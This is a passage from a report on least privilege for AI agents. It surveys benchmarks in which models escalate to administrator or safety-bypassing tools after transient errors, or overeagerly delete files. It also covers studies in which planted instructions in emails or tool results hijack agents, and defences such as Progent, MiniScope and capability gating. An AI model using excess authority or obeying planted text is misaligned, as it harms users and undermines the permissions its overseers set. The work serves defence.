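Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 64.9% and 55.9% of scenarios, respectively. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in less than 10%.

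Most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed a failure. It started with a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios. It escalated after trying one weaker tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35. Runs in which a retry succeeded had usually ended by then, leaving fewer that could escalate, so the chance of escalating at each step rose even faster than these counts.

The rate of over-privileged choices also varied with the type of excess privilege. Llama-3.1-8B made such choices in 72.7% of the scenarios that offered administrator-level authority and 74.1% of those that offered a way around a safety check, but in 28.3% of those where the stronger tool affected more users or systems than the request did. Most of the other models were also least likely to overreach in this last group. Yang and colleagues suggest that models favour tools that remove obstacles, which would fit the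 effect of the faults.

### What safety training, instructions and further training changed

Conventional safety training did not fix the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because none of the requests in ToolPrivBench is harmful, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has nothing to refuse.

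Agents did better with a written instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to stay at the same privilege level before escalating. They made over-privileged choices less often, but the effect weakened as failures accumulated.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models to prefer lower-privilege tools. They first trained the models on 1,994 examples of careful tool use, then on new scenarios with a reward of 1 for finishing with lower-privilege tools alone and −1 for escalating too early. The over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it that reasons at length before acting ended at 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on three tests of general ability.

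The training and test scenarios did not overlap, but in both sets a lower-privilege tool fails once and then works, so the models may partly have learned to expect that pattern. Tu and Tu also trained a small model on terminal and MCP tasks. Daniel Vaughan's *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the model's excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Tu and Tu's setup is different, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

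### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

An agent can hardly prefer the least powerful tool if it cannot tell which one that is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling each tool with its privilege would help. In October, they ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. In some runs, they added a label to each tool's description that gave a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Other runs used the least-privilege instruction from the original study, or both the instruction and the label. Control runs had a note about the tool's typical response time. The agents could ignore the labels, notes and instruction.

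The runs without notes or instructions also serve as a check on the original results. The last column below counts every use of a higher-privilege tool, including uses after the agent had tried all three weaker ones.

| Model | Escalated early, June study | Escalated early, October study | Used a higher-privilege tool at any point, October study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
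| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not tested | 63.4% | 87.7% |

ToolPrivBench's main measure evidently misses a lot. It stops counting once the agent has called each lower-privilege tool once, even though the errors were temporary and every one of those tools would have worked on a second call. Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained on the main measure, at 18.0%, but it ended up using a higher-privilege tool in 87.3% of scenarios.

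A low rate can also mean that an agent got little done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, received three errors and reported the failure to the user. An organisation might well prefer that to an unnecessary administrator override, but the task was still not completed. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, so its low rate in October is weak evidence of restraint. The large gap between Llama's two results is also a reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model. The studies differed in tool order and in how they ran the models, and the October study ran each condition only once.

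The privilege label reduced early escalation by 12 to 19 percentage points on five of the models. The response-time note produced no such reduction, and it made early escalation significantly more common on two models. The label's content therefore mattered, not just the extra text.

In most cases, though, the label only delayed the escalation. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, it tried one standard tool, got an error and escalated. With the label, it tried all three standard tools, got three errors and then used the same higher-privilege tool as before. With the label and the instruction together, it retried the first tool, which worked. The share of tasks that agents completed without any higher-privilege tool therefore gives a better idea of what each measure achieved:

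| Model | Neither | Label | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
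| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |

The instruction probably helped more than the label because it specified what agents should do after an error. Both are easy to add, but even with the best combination, most models used excess authority or failed to finish in more than two thirds of scenarios.

The labels were also better than an organisation could expect its own to be, because they separated the weaker tools from the stronger ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the label values with random ones, and most of the effect remained. This is reassuring about honest labelling mistakes, but an agent that keeps following labels when some are wrong may also follow one written by a malicious tool server.

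Parkinson and colleagues also ran the three smallest models without injected faults. Qwen3-8B then used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%, so most of their overreach was a reaction to failure. An outage in an ordinary HR system could therefore lead an agent to use administrator access to the same records. Organisations that give agents both kinds of access have a security reason, as well as a practical one, to keep the ordinary system working.

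### Broader shortcuts and vague requests

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose skills and tools. A skill is a written set of instructions for one kind of task, often with limits on what the agent may do. In one test, the model chooses from 20 skills for email, online shopping or files. In another, it receives a skill and chooses tools to carry it out. Broader options usually require fewer details from the model, which makes them easier to choose.

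Claude Opus 4.7 failed least often when choosing skills, at 35.5%, and GPT-5.4 most often, at 52.7%. In nearly all of these failures, the model chose a skill with more privilege than the request needed. When choosing tools, the ten models went beyond the reference set in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. That range probably overstates the danger, because Li and colleagues count any tool outside the set as over-privilege, even a harmless extra. The models also only named their choices, without performing the tasks. Still, the skill results suggest that the best models' low rates on ToolPrivBench do not extend to every kind of choice.

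Users add to the problem by giving incomplete instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on such instructions. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary on what the agent should do, and hints that an action could have wide effects barely made the agents more hesitant. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up a messy folder. A cautious agent deletes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old configuration file that holds the only copy of the production credentials.

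Such tests are difficult to design. If the request spells out exactly what the agent may touch, the agent only has to follow the text, and the test doesn't measure whether it can work out the limits itself. This may be one reason rates vary so much between studies. *DelegationBench* (2026) summarises results from AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, and less often if they asked the user first.

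### From simulated tools to deployed agents

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real deployment. The researchers connected agents to ten existing MCP servers in an isolated, resettable environment, with 122 tools for email, files, cloud infrastructure and other services. They gave the agents 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and planted malicious instructions in what the agents read.

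The attacks succeeded in 84.8% of cases on average across GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3. Agents that chose each step as they went along followed the planted instruction in 90.6% of cases, compared with 79.1% for agents that wrote a complete plan first. Planning first helped every model except DeepSeek-v3. Zhang and colleagues used carefully disguised attacks and no defences beyond the models themselves, so a protected system should do better. Their study measures how easily an attacker can take over an agent's privileges, not how often agents use too much privilege on their own, so its 84.8% is not comparable with ToolPrivBench's 64.9%.

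Simulated tools have an advantage for that second question because the researchers know that a weaker tool would have worked, having built it that way, and can repeat the same failure for every model without damaging anything. In a live system, an investigator might never find out whether an agent that used an administrator account after an error had a good reason to.

Simulations cannot establish how often this happens in ordinary work. Every ToolPrivBench scenario offers the agent three unnecessary shortcuts and three tools that fail on the first call. A company whose agents have no such shortcuts would see no over-privileged choices of this kind, whichever model they used. In real work, a service may also stay down for hours, the stronger tool may fail too, and few tasks offer six interchangeable ways to finish in a single call. Yang and colleagues leave larger tool sets and longer tasks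 to future work.

Newer models have also been released since these tests. Parkinson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in October but used the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their privilege labels. Results differ enough between models in these studies that an organisation should test the model it uses, with its own tools and some deliberately introduced failures.

The results also show a problem with the common practice of matching permissions to an identity's past activity, which Microsoft recommends in its 2021 report. This practice removes permissions an agent never uses, but it can keep ones the agent uses unnecessarily. If an agent has been using an administrator tool after every brief outage, its logs will make the administrator right look necessary. A reviewer who applies AC-6(7) to an agent therefore has to check whether a weaker permission would have been enough each time,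 and can't determine that from a usage report alone.

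## Can an agent's permissions be fitted to each task?

An organisation could base an agent's permissions on its current task, as AC-6 suggests, rather than on its past activity. This is difficult because a general-purpose agent receives its task as a sentence and discovers parts of the work along the way.

Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. An agent in effect writes a new program for each request, so there is nothing to inspect in advance.

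*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs access to Slack, which nobody could have predicted from the request. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both instructions arrive by email, and both require a permission the agent doesn't have yet. Refusing all new permissions would break the user's task, but granting them all would let the attack through.

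### Five ways to narrow access

The earlier example of a GitHub token gave an agent about 40 tools when its user only wanted a summary of the open issues in one repository. A system could narrow that access in five ways:

| What the system limits | Limit for the issue summary |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | Two tools, one to list issues and one to read them |
| Which calls it may make | Calls to those two tools, with all others refused |
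| Which arguments a call may have | This repository only, and open issues only |
| How much data comes back | The text of each issue, without its author's contact details |
| What a sub-agent receives | The right to read one issue |

Hiding a tool is useful only if the software also refuses calls to it, since a model can produce the name of a tool it has not been shown. Checking only the tool's name doesn't restrict the arguments an agent can pass to it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three popular developer kits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks each call with its actual arguments before running it. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund €10,000 as easily as €10, unless the developer or the payment service sets a limit.

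Limits on arguments can also reduce the data a tool returns, for instance by letting the agent fetch only the 20 most recent emails. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reduces the data an agent sends by removing unnecessary personal details from its tool calls. Its 90 test scenarios used simulated model behaviour, so they cannot show how often real agents share too much.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes CapScope, a system that sets permissions for coding agents and their sub-agents. CapScope predicts a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository. When the agent later delegates a subtask, it proposes what access the sub-agent should get, and CapScope derives the sub-agent's permissions from the ceiling.

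### Progent

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, checks both the tool and the arguments of every call. Its policies consist of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. For a request to summarise the open issues in a repository called acme/webshop, with simplified tool names, the policy could be:

```
allow list_issues when { owner == "acme", repo == "webshop", state == "open" }
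allow read_issue  when { owner == "acme", repo == "webshop" }
```

No rule mentions any other tool, and Progent blocks whatever the rules do not allow. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes the first policy. It has seen no outside text at this point.
2. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the call with the policy, applying "forbid" rules before "allow" rules. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.
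3. After the call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result, which could contain an attacker's text.
4. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. If not, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

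If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent automatically replaces $P$ with $P'$ only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Suppose the first call returns issues 12, 15 and 31. The model can then restrict the second rule to those three numbers, and the change takes effect immediately. If issue 15 contains an instruction to look in acme/payments as well, adding that repository would widen the policy, so Progent prompts for approval.

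Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten kinds of agent. GPT-4o both ran the agents and wrote the policies. According to the May 2026 version of the paper, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. The paper gives no figures for delay or expense, but both probably increase noticeably because the design adds a model call at the start and at least one more after each tool call.

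The AgentDojo results depended on who could approve a wider policy:

| Handling of policy changes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Progent narrows the policy but refuses to widen it | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Progent accepts every change | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

The headline figure of 1.0% comes from the setting that accepts every change, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. In that setting, the solver's check had no effect on the result. The figure mostly shows that the planted text seldom led GPT-4o to write a harmful rule. That is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one set of attacks. The guarantee that a policy cannot widen without approval, however, does not depend on what the model does.

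The 0% for human review is also optimistic, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who never lets the agent send money to an unrestricted recipient and always rejects an attacker's address. Real reviewers get tired of approving requests, as the Claude Code experiment showed. Progent would at least send them fewer requests, since only 6% of its policy changes needed approval.

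The AgentDojo test also left reading largely unrestricted because a general policy allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. The results are therefore better evidence about preventing harmful actions than about limiting what an agent can see.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the OAuth scopes that services already publish and finds the smallest set that covers the agent's plan, so a model doesn't have to write the policy.

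MiniScope first reads each service's documentation to find which operations each scope permits. It then places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the second permits everything the first does. Scope names don't reliably indicate this order. In Google Calendar, the scope whose name suggests read access to all events permitted fewer operations than the one for reading public events.

When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. Let $V_i$ be the scopes that permit operation $i$, and let $x_v$ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope $v$ and 0 if it does not. MiniScope then solves

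$$\text{minimise } \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_i} x_v \geq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

A scope's breadth is the number of operations it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately would not always keep the total number of permitted operations to a minimum. Suppose the agent needs to list calendars and read events. One scope permits listing and two other operations, a second permits reading and three others, and a third permits both plus three others. The first two scopes together permit seven operations, while the third permits only five. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations have more than one route to them through the hierarchy.

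This way of counting treats all operations as equally dangerous, so a scope that permits one read and one deletion scores lower than one that permits five reads. Zhu and colleagues note that an organisation can substitute its own weights, and it would be wise to do so.

If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope prompts the user to refuse them or to allow them once, for the session or always. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks every call. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, but the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The revised plan needs full access to Gmail, and the user refuses the unexpectedly broad request. The refusal blocks both the deletion and the reply the user wanted.

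Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1–6% to the running time according to the paper's abstract, or 1–7% according to its introduction. For comparison, they had language models choose the scopes. Proprietary models found the best set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%, at an estimated extra cost of $0.063 per request. MiniScope also found six existing connectors with more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the user's habits.

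The evaluation summary does not give an attack success rate. MiniScope guarantees that the agent can never make a call outside the scopes the user approved, so the protection is only as fine-grained as those scopes. Once the user has allowed sending, MiniScope does not check the recipient. It would also do little for a service with broad scopes, such as GitHub's classic ones.

Permissions can also build up, because MiniScope keeps everything the user has already granted and looks only for the smallest addition. It discards session permissions when the session ends, but an "always allow" permission lasts until the user revokes it. An agent can then pass every check while holding permissions that no current task needs. *CreepScope* (2026) also distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over the life of a permission.

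### Showing a tool only when the task needs it

Some systems work at an earlier stage and limit which tools the agent can see. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits the agent's tools before deployment, then filters them at every step so that the agent sees only the ones it needs at that point.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, add a measure of risk. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, each tool has a contract listing the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. To send an email, for example, the system must first have a fact called "recipient confirmed". A search program looks for the chain of tools with the lowest score from the current state to the goal:

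$$\text{score} = \text{number of steps} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}$$

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The weight $\lambda$ sets how many extra steps the system will add to avoid risk. The agent then sees only the next tool or tools on the chosen chain, and a risky tool stays hidden until its authorisation is in place. For example, the agent never sees the tool for sending email if the goal is only a summary.

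Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. They planted instructions in 80 of the tasks, in three different wordings, and used a program that obeyed the planted instruction whenever the tool it named was visible:

| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
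| All that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| With risk-aware gating, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| With risk-aware gating, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

At the lower weight, the system chose dangerous shortcuts over longer routes that included an authorisation step. It then withheld the dangerous tool, so half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed.

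Tests on seven real language models gave the same result, with 25% of attacks succeeding under the shortest-route method and none under gating. Gating used about 17% more model tokens. The identical 25% for every model is probably weak evidence about the models, because it matches the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu had built with a dangerous shortcut. Where the provider supported it, their software also forced the models to pick a tool from a very short list.

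Each test task also came with its goal already written in the system's own terms. In a real deployment, something has to turn a request like "sort out this customer's complaint" into such a goal, and the experiment didn't test that step.

The method doesn't check the arguments of tool calls either. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to confirm the recipient of the reply, so the email-sending tool can become available just after the agent has read a malicious message. If that message supplies a different address, gating will not stop the agent from using it. Iyer and Babu list bad arguments among the problems their method does not address.

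### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which puts a price on additional authority so that no system has to predict exactly what a task needs. They have not yet run any trials.

The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions, such as reading issues in two public repositories. Its owner also defines an envelope, the largest set of permissions the agent can get without a policy change. Within the envelope, the agent can request extra permissions as leases, which expire automatically. In the example settings, a read lease lasts at most 60 minutes and a write lease at most 20. Each lease uses up part of a budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws everything above the baseline.

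The price depends partly on how close the agent has come to a dangerous combination. Following a guideline known as the Agents Rule of Two, the system tracks three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. If a session has acquired $k$ of the three, the cost per minute is

$$\frac{1}{1 - k/3} \sum_g h_g w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the power of leased permission $g$ (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration) and $h_g$ is a surcharge for repeated requests. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With three it would be infinite, and the system refuses the request whatever the budget. The properties remain attached to the session after a lease ends, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

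Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has read access to public issues, so the multiplier starts at 1.5, and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access lets the agent change something public, which raises the multiplier to 3 for both permissions. The total is then $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then requests write access and releases it after another six, uses 93 units, including a small surcharge. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

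In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. It does not have enough units for the ninth, so the owner receives one request covering 22 private repositories while the agent is supposed to be summarizing an issue. The system also blocks the agent from publishing anything, because that would complete the forbidden combination. However, the agent has had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, which is ample time to read them.

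These figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the mechanism. The limits would hold even if the agent ignored the prices, as long as every credential it can reach goes through the system and someone has labelled the three properties correctly. Both conditions are hard to meet. The combination rule would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, and an attacker could stop the agent from working by exhausting the budget.

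It is uncertain whether agents would respond to the prices. In the experiment with privilege labels, which included a cost from 1 to 10, most agents delayed using a powerful tool but still used it eventually. Those costs had no consequences, though, so an enforced budget might work better.

### When the estimate is wrong

Every system that fits permissions to a task depends on an estimate of what the task needs. The estimate can be too narrow, too broad, or influenced by an attacker.

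Models often choose permissions that are too broad or too narrow, as the AuthBench results showed. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues suggests that even proprietary models miss the smallest set of scopes in 17–30% of cases. However, which set is smallest depends on the costs assigned to the scopes, and many Microsoft Graph tasks have several minimal sets. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose between options without discussing whether the best answer is unique.

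MiniScope calculates exactly the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs, but the plan is itself an estimate, made by a model that may have read an attacker's email. If the plan is malicious, those permissions are still enough to carry it out. Zhu and colleagues rely on the user to notice the attack, which is reasonable when the user asks for a reply and is prompted to grant full mailbox access, but much less so when the attack uses the same scope as the task.

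Making the estimate before the agent reads anything from outside keeps attackers from influencing it. CapScope does this, as does Progent when it writes its first policy. But such an estimate cannot include needs that come up later, like Slack access in the to-do example. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks on AgentDojo when Progent could widen the policy than when the first policy stayed fixed.

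If the system does update its estimate, it has to read text that an attacker may have written. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update step, including text that told the policy model to allow every tool. Even with automatic approval, these raised the attack success rate only marginally. Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed in 2025, also has a language model write the policy for each task, but Shi and colleagues criticise it for having no exact check on the result. With Progent's solver, an attacker who fools the model still needs someone to approve the wider policy.

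Iyer and Babu found that the protection from gating depends on where an authorisation comes from. When they let planted text create the "recipient confirmed" fact, the attack rate under gating rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without gating. A system can trust a confirmation from the user or a verified record, but not one it extracted from an email.

Fixed outer limits reduce the damage from a bad estimate of what a task needs. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a classifier that estimates the current task's needs with a ceiling for the employee's role and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier is wrong or an attacker fools it, the agent cannot go beyond the ceiling. The envelope in elastic least privilege has the same purpose. Such a limit has to cover every task the role might involve, so it is much broader than any single task needs.

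Follow-up requests make it harder to fit permissions to each task. After an agent has commented on an issue, the user may ask it to summarise the same issue. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the system could clear the agent's context and estimate the required permissions again, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. If the system keeps the context, text the agent read during the first task may affect the new estimate. They regard updating permissions securely in that situation as an open research problem.

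Errors are easiest to avoid when the task is routine. On ASB, many of Progent's remaining failures involved malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones in name and description, and handwritten rules reduced successful attacks to 0%. A company that wants an issue summary every morning can write the two rules once, have someone review them and keep them as a record of what the task requires, which would also serve as evidence for AC-6. For a request such as "sort out this customer's complaint", the company has to choose between a broad fixed limit and an agent that sometimes stops to ask.

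## Why can permitted tools add up to a forbidden capability?

An agent with exactly the permissions its task needs can still do something nobody allowed. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry pay benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. Suppose the list includes outside advisers, and company policy keeps salary data inside the company.

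The file store confirms that the user may read the spreadsheet, and the mail server confirms that she may write to the list. Neither checks whether the spreadsheet's salary data may go to the list, because the file store doesn't record where the text goes next and the mail server doesn't record where it came from.

Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering. It can happen without an attacker or a faulty tool. The leak is a composed capability, an effect that several permitted tool calls produce only in combination. None of the four permissions is a privileged access right, so A.8.2 does not apply to them.

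### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a simple model of such effects. A capability is anything the system can do or obtain. A rule lists capabilities that together give another one. Three rules describe the salary example:

1. Reading the salary file gives salary data in the agent's context.
2. Salary data in the context and the summarising tool together give a summary containing salary data.
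3. That summary and the email tool together give salary data outside the company.

The closure of a set of capabilities $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything the agent can reach from $A$ by applying the rules. To compute it, start with $A$ and keep adding the result of every rule whose conditions are all present:

$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{v : \text{some rule } S \to v \text{ has } S \subseteq C_i\}$$

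The computation stops when a round adds nothing new. If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, then $A$ is safe when $\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \emptyset$. For the salary agent, the computation runs as follows:

| Round | Newly reached | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the salary file, fetch web pages, summarise, send email | |
| 1 | Salary data in the context | 1 |
| 2 | Summary containing salary data | 2 |
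| 3 | Salary data outside the company (forbidden) | 3 |

The agent's four tools are therefore unsafe together, but every pair is safe under these rules, because the leak requires all three of reading, summarising and emailing. A reviewer who checked only pairs would miss the leak.

The three rules are also incomplete. The agent could paste the figures into an email, so reading and emailing are enough without the summary. It could also include the figures in the address of a web page it requests, and the site's owner could find them in the server's log. Reading the file and fetching web pages are therefore also dangerous together, although fetching a page looks harmless. The closure calculation is exact, but it can only find dangers that follow from the written rules.

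### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's main theorem is that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs three capabilities, $a$, $b$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden, and a single rule that $a$ and $b$ together give $f$.

- $\mathrm{cl}(\{a\}) = \{a\}$, so $\{a\}$ is safe.
- $\mathrm{cl}(\{b\}) = \{b\}$, so $\{b\}$ is safe.
- $\mathrm{cl}(\{a, b\}) = \{a, b, f\}$, so the union is unsafe.

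Even if an approver has correctly judged that reading the salary file and sending email are each safe on their own, that does not show that an agent may hold both permissions.

The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, each capability the agent reached would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. That starting capability would be in one of the two original sets, so the agent could have reached the same result with that set alone.

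Removing permissions, however, never makes a safe set unsafe, because the set's closure either shrinks or stays the same. This is a formal argument for least privilege. It also means that an organisation can describe every dangerous combination by listing the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one member is removed. An agent is unsafe exactly when its tools include every tool in one of these sets.

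### The work for 40 tools

An agent with 40 tools, about as many as the GitHub token described earlier provided, can combine them into 780 pairs, 9,880 triples or 91,390 sets of four. The 40 tools have about 1.1 trillion subsets in all.

To check whether this agent is safe, an organisation only needs to compute one closure, the set of all capabilities the agent can reach. This takes time proportional to $n + mk$ for $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules with at most $k$ conditions each. If a changed tool adds a rule, the organisation first checks whether the agent can already reach all of the rule's conditions. If it can't, the closure stays the same. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the model into a database query language to reuse known methods for updating results after a change.

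Finding out which tools to separate is harder. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The follow-up repeats the claim, but a fast method does exist, so the claim can be right only if P = NP. A test of three tools computes the closure of the full set and of each pair. The set is minimal unsafe if the first closure is unsafe and the other three are safe. Testing a set of $s$ tools takes $s + 1$ closures.

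The hard problems are finding the smallest unsafe set of tools and listing all the minimal ones. A construction in Spera's proof shows why. The tools belong to groups, which may overlap, and the forbidden result requires at least one tool from every group. Finding the smallest unsafe set is then the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. The list of minimal sets can also be very long. If 40 tools form 20 separate pairs and the result requires one tool from each pair, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets.

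Real tool collections are probably much easier to check, since a leak usually needs only a source of data and a way to send it out. If no minimal unsafe set has more than three tools, a computer can find every such set by testing 10,700 combinations: the 40 single tools, the pairs and the triples. Writing the rules takes longer, because somebody has to judge what each combination makes possible. At one minute each, a reviewer would need 13 hours for the pairs and about 165 for the triples.

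Spera also claims that capabilities bring diminishing returns as a set grows, and uses this to guarantee the performance of a simple method for choosing new ones. The three-capability example contradicts the claim because $a$ and $b$ each add one capability on their own but add three together. The main theorem depends on neither of these claims.

### Older results

Spera concedes it is "not a new mathematical observation" that safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. This also happens in systems of "if A and B, then C" statements, which logicians call Horn clauses, and security researchers have studied how privileges combine for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to agents. Spera works at Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method.

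Computer scientists found a related problem in the 1980s with non-interference, the property that the actions of users with secret access don't affect what other users can observe. Two systems that each have non-interference can lose it when they are connected, a problem which McCullough (1988) examined in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that the property survives if there is no feedback, meaning that no system's output returns to it through another. They also gave a way to connect systems that preserves non-interference when there is feedback.

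The simpler of the two theorems offers little protection for an agent, because feedback is normal: every tool result returns to the model and influences the next call. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990), however, showed that a system built from parts that satisfy a security property called restrictiveness also satisfies it as a whole. Designers can therefore get guarantees about the whole system by checking its parts, provided they choose a property that is preserved when the parts are combined.

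In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system in their model, whether a user or program could ever acquire a particular right to a particular object. In the model, a table records who holds which rights to what, and commands check the table before adding or removing rights, or creating or destroying users and objects. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, no such algorithm exists even when rights can only increase. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither in the general proof.

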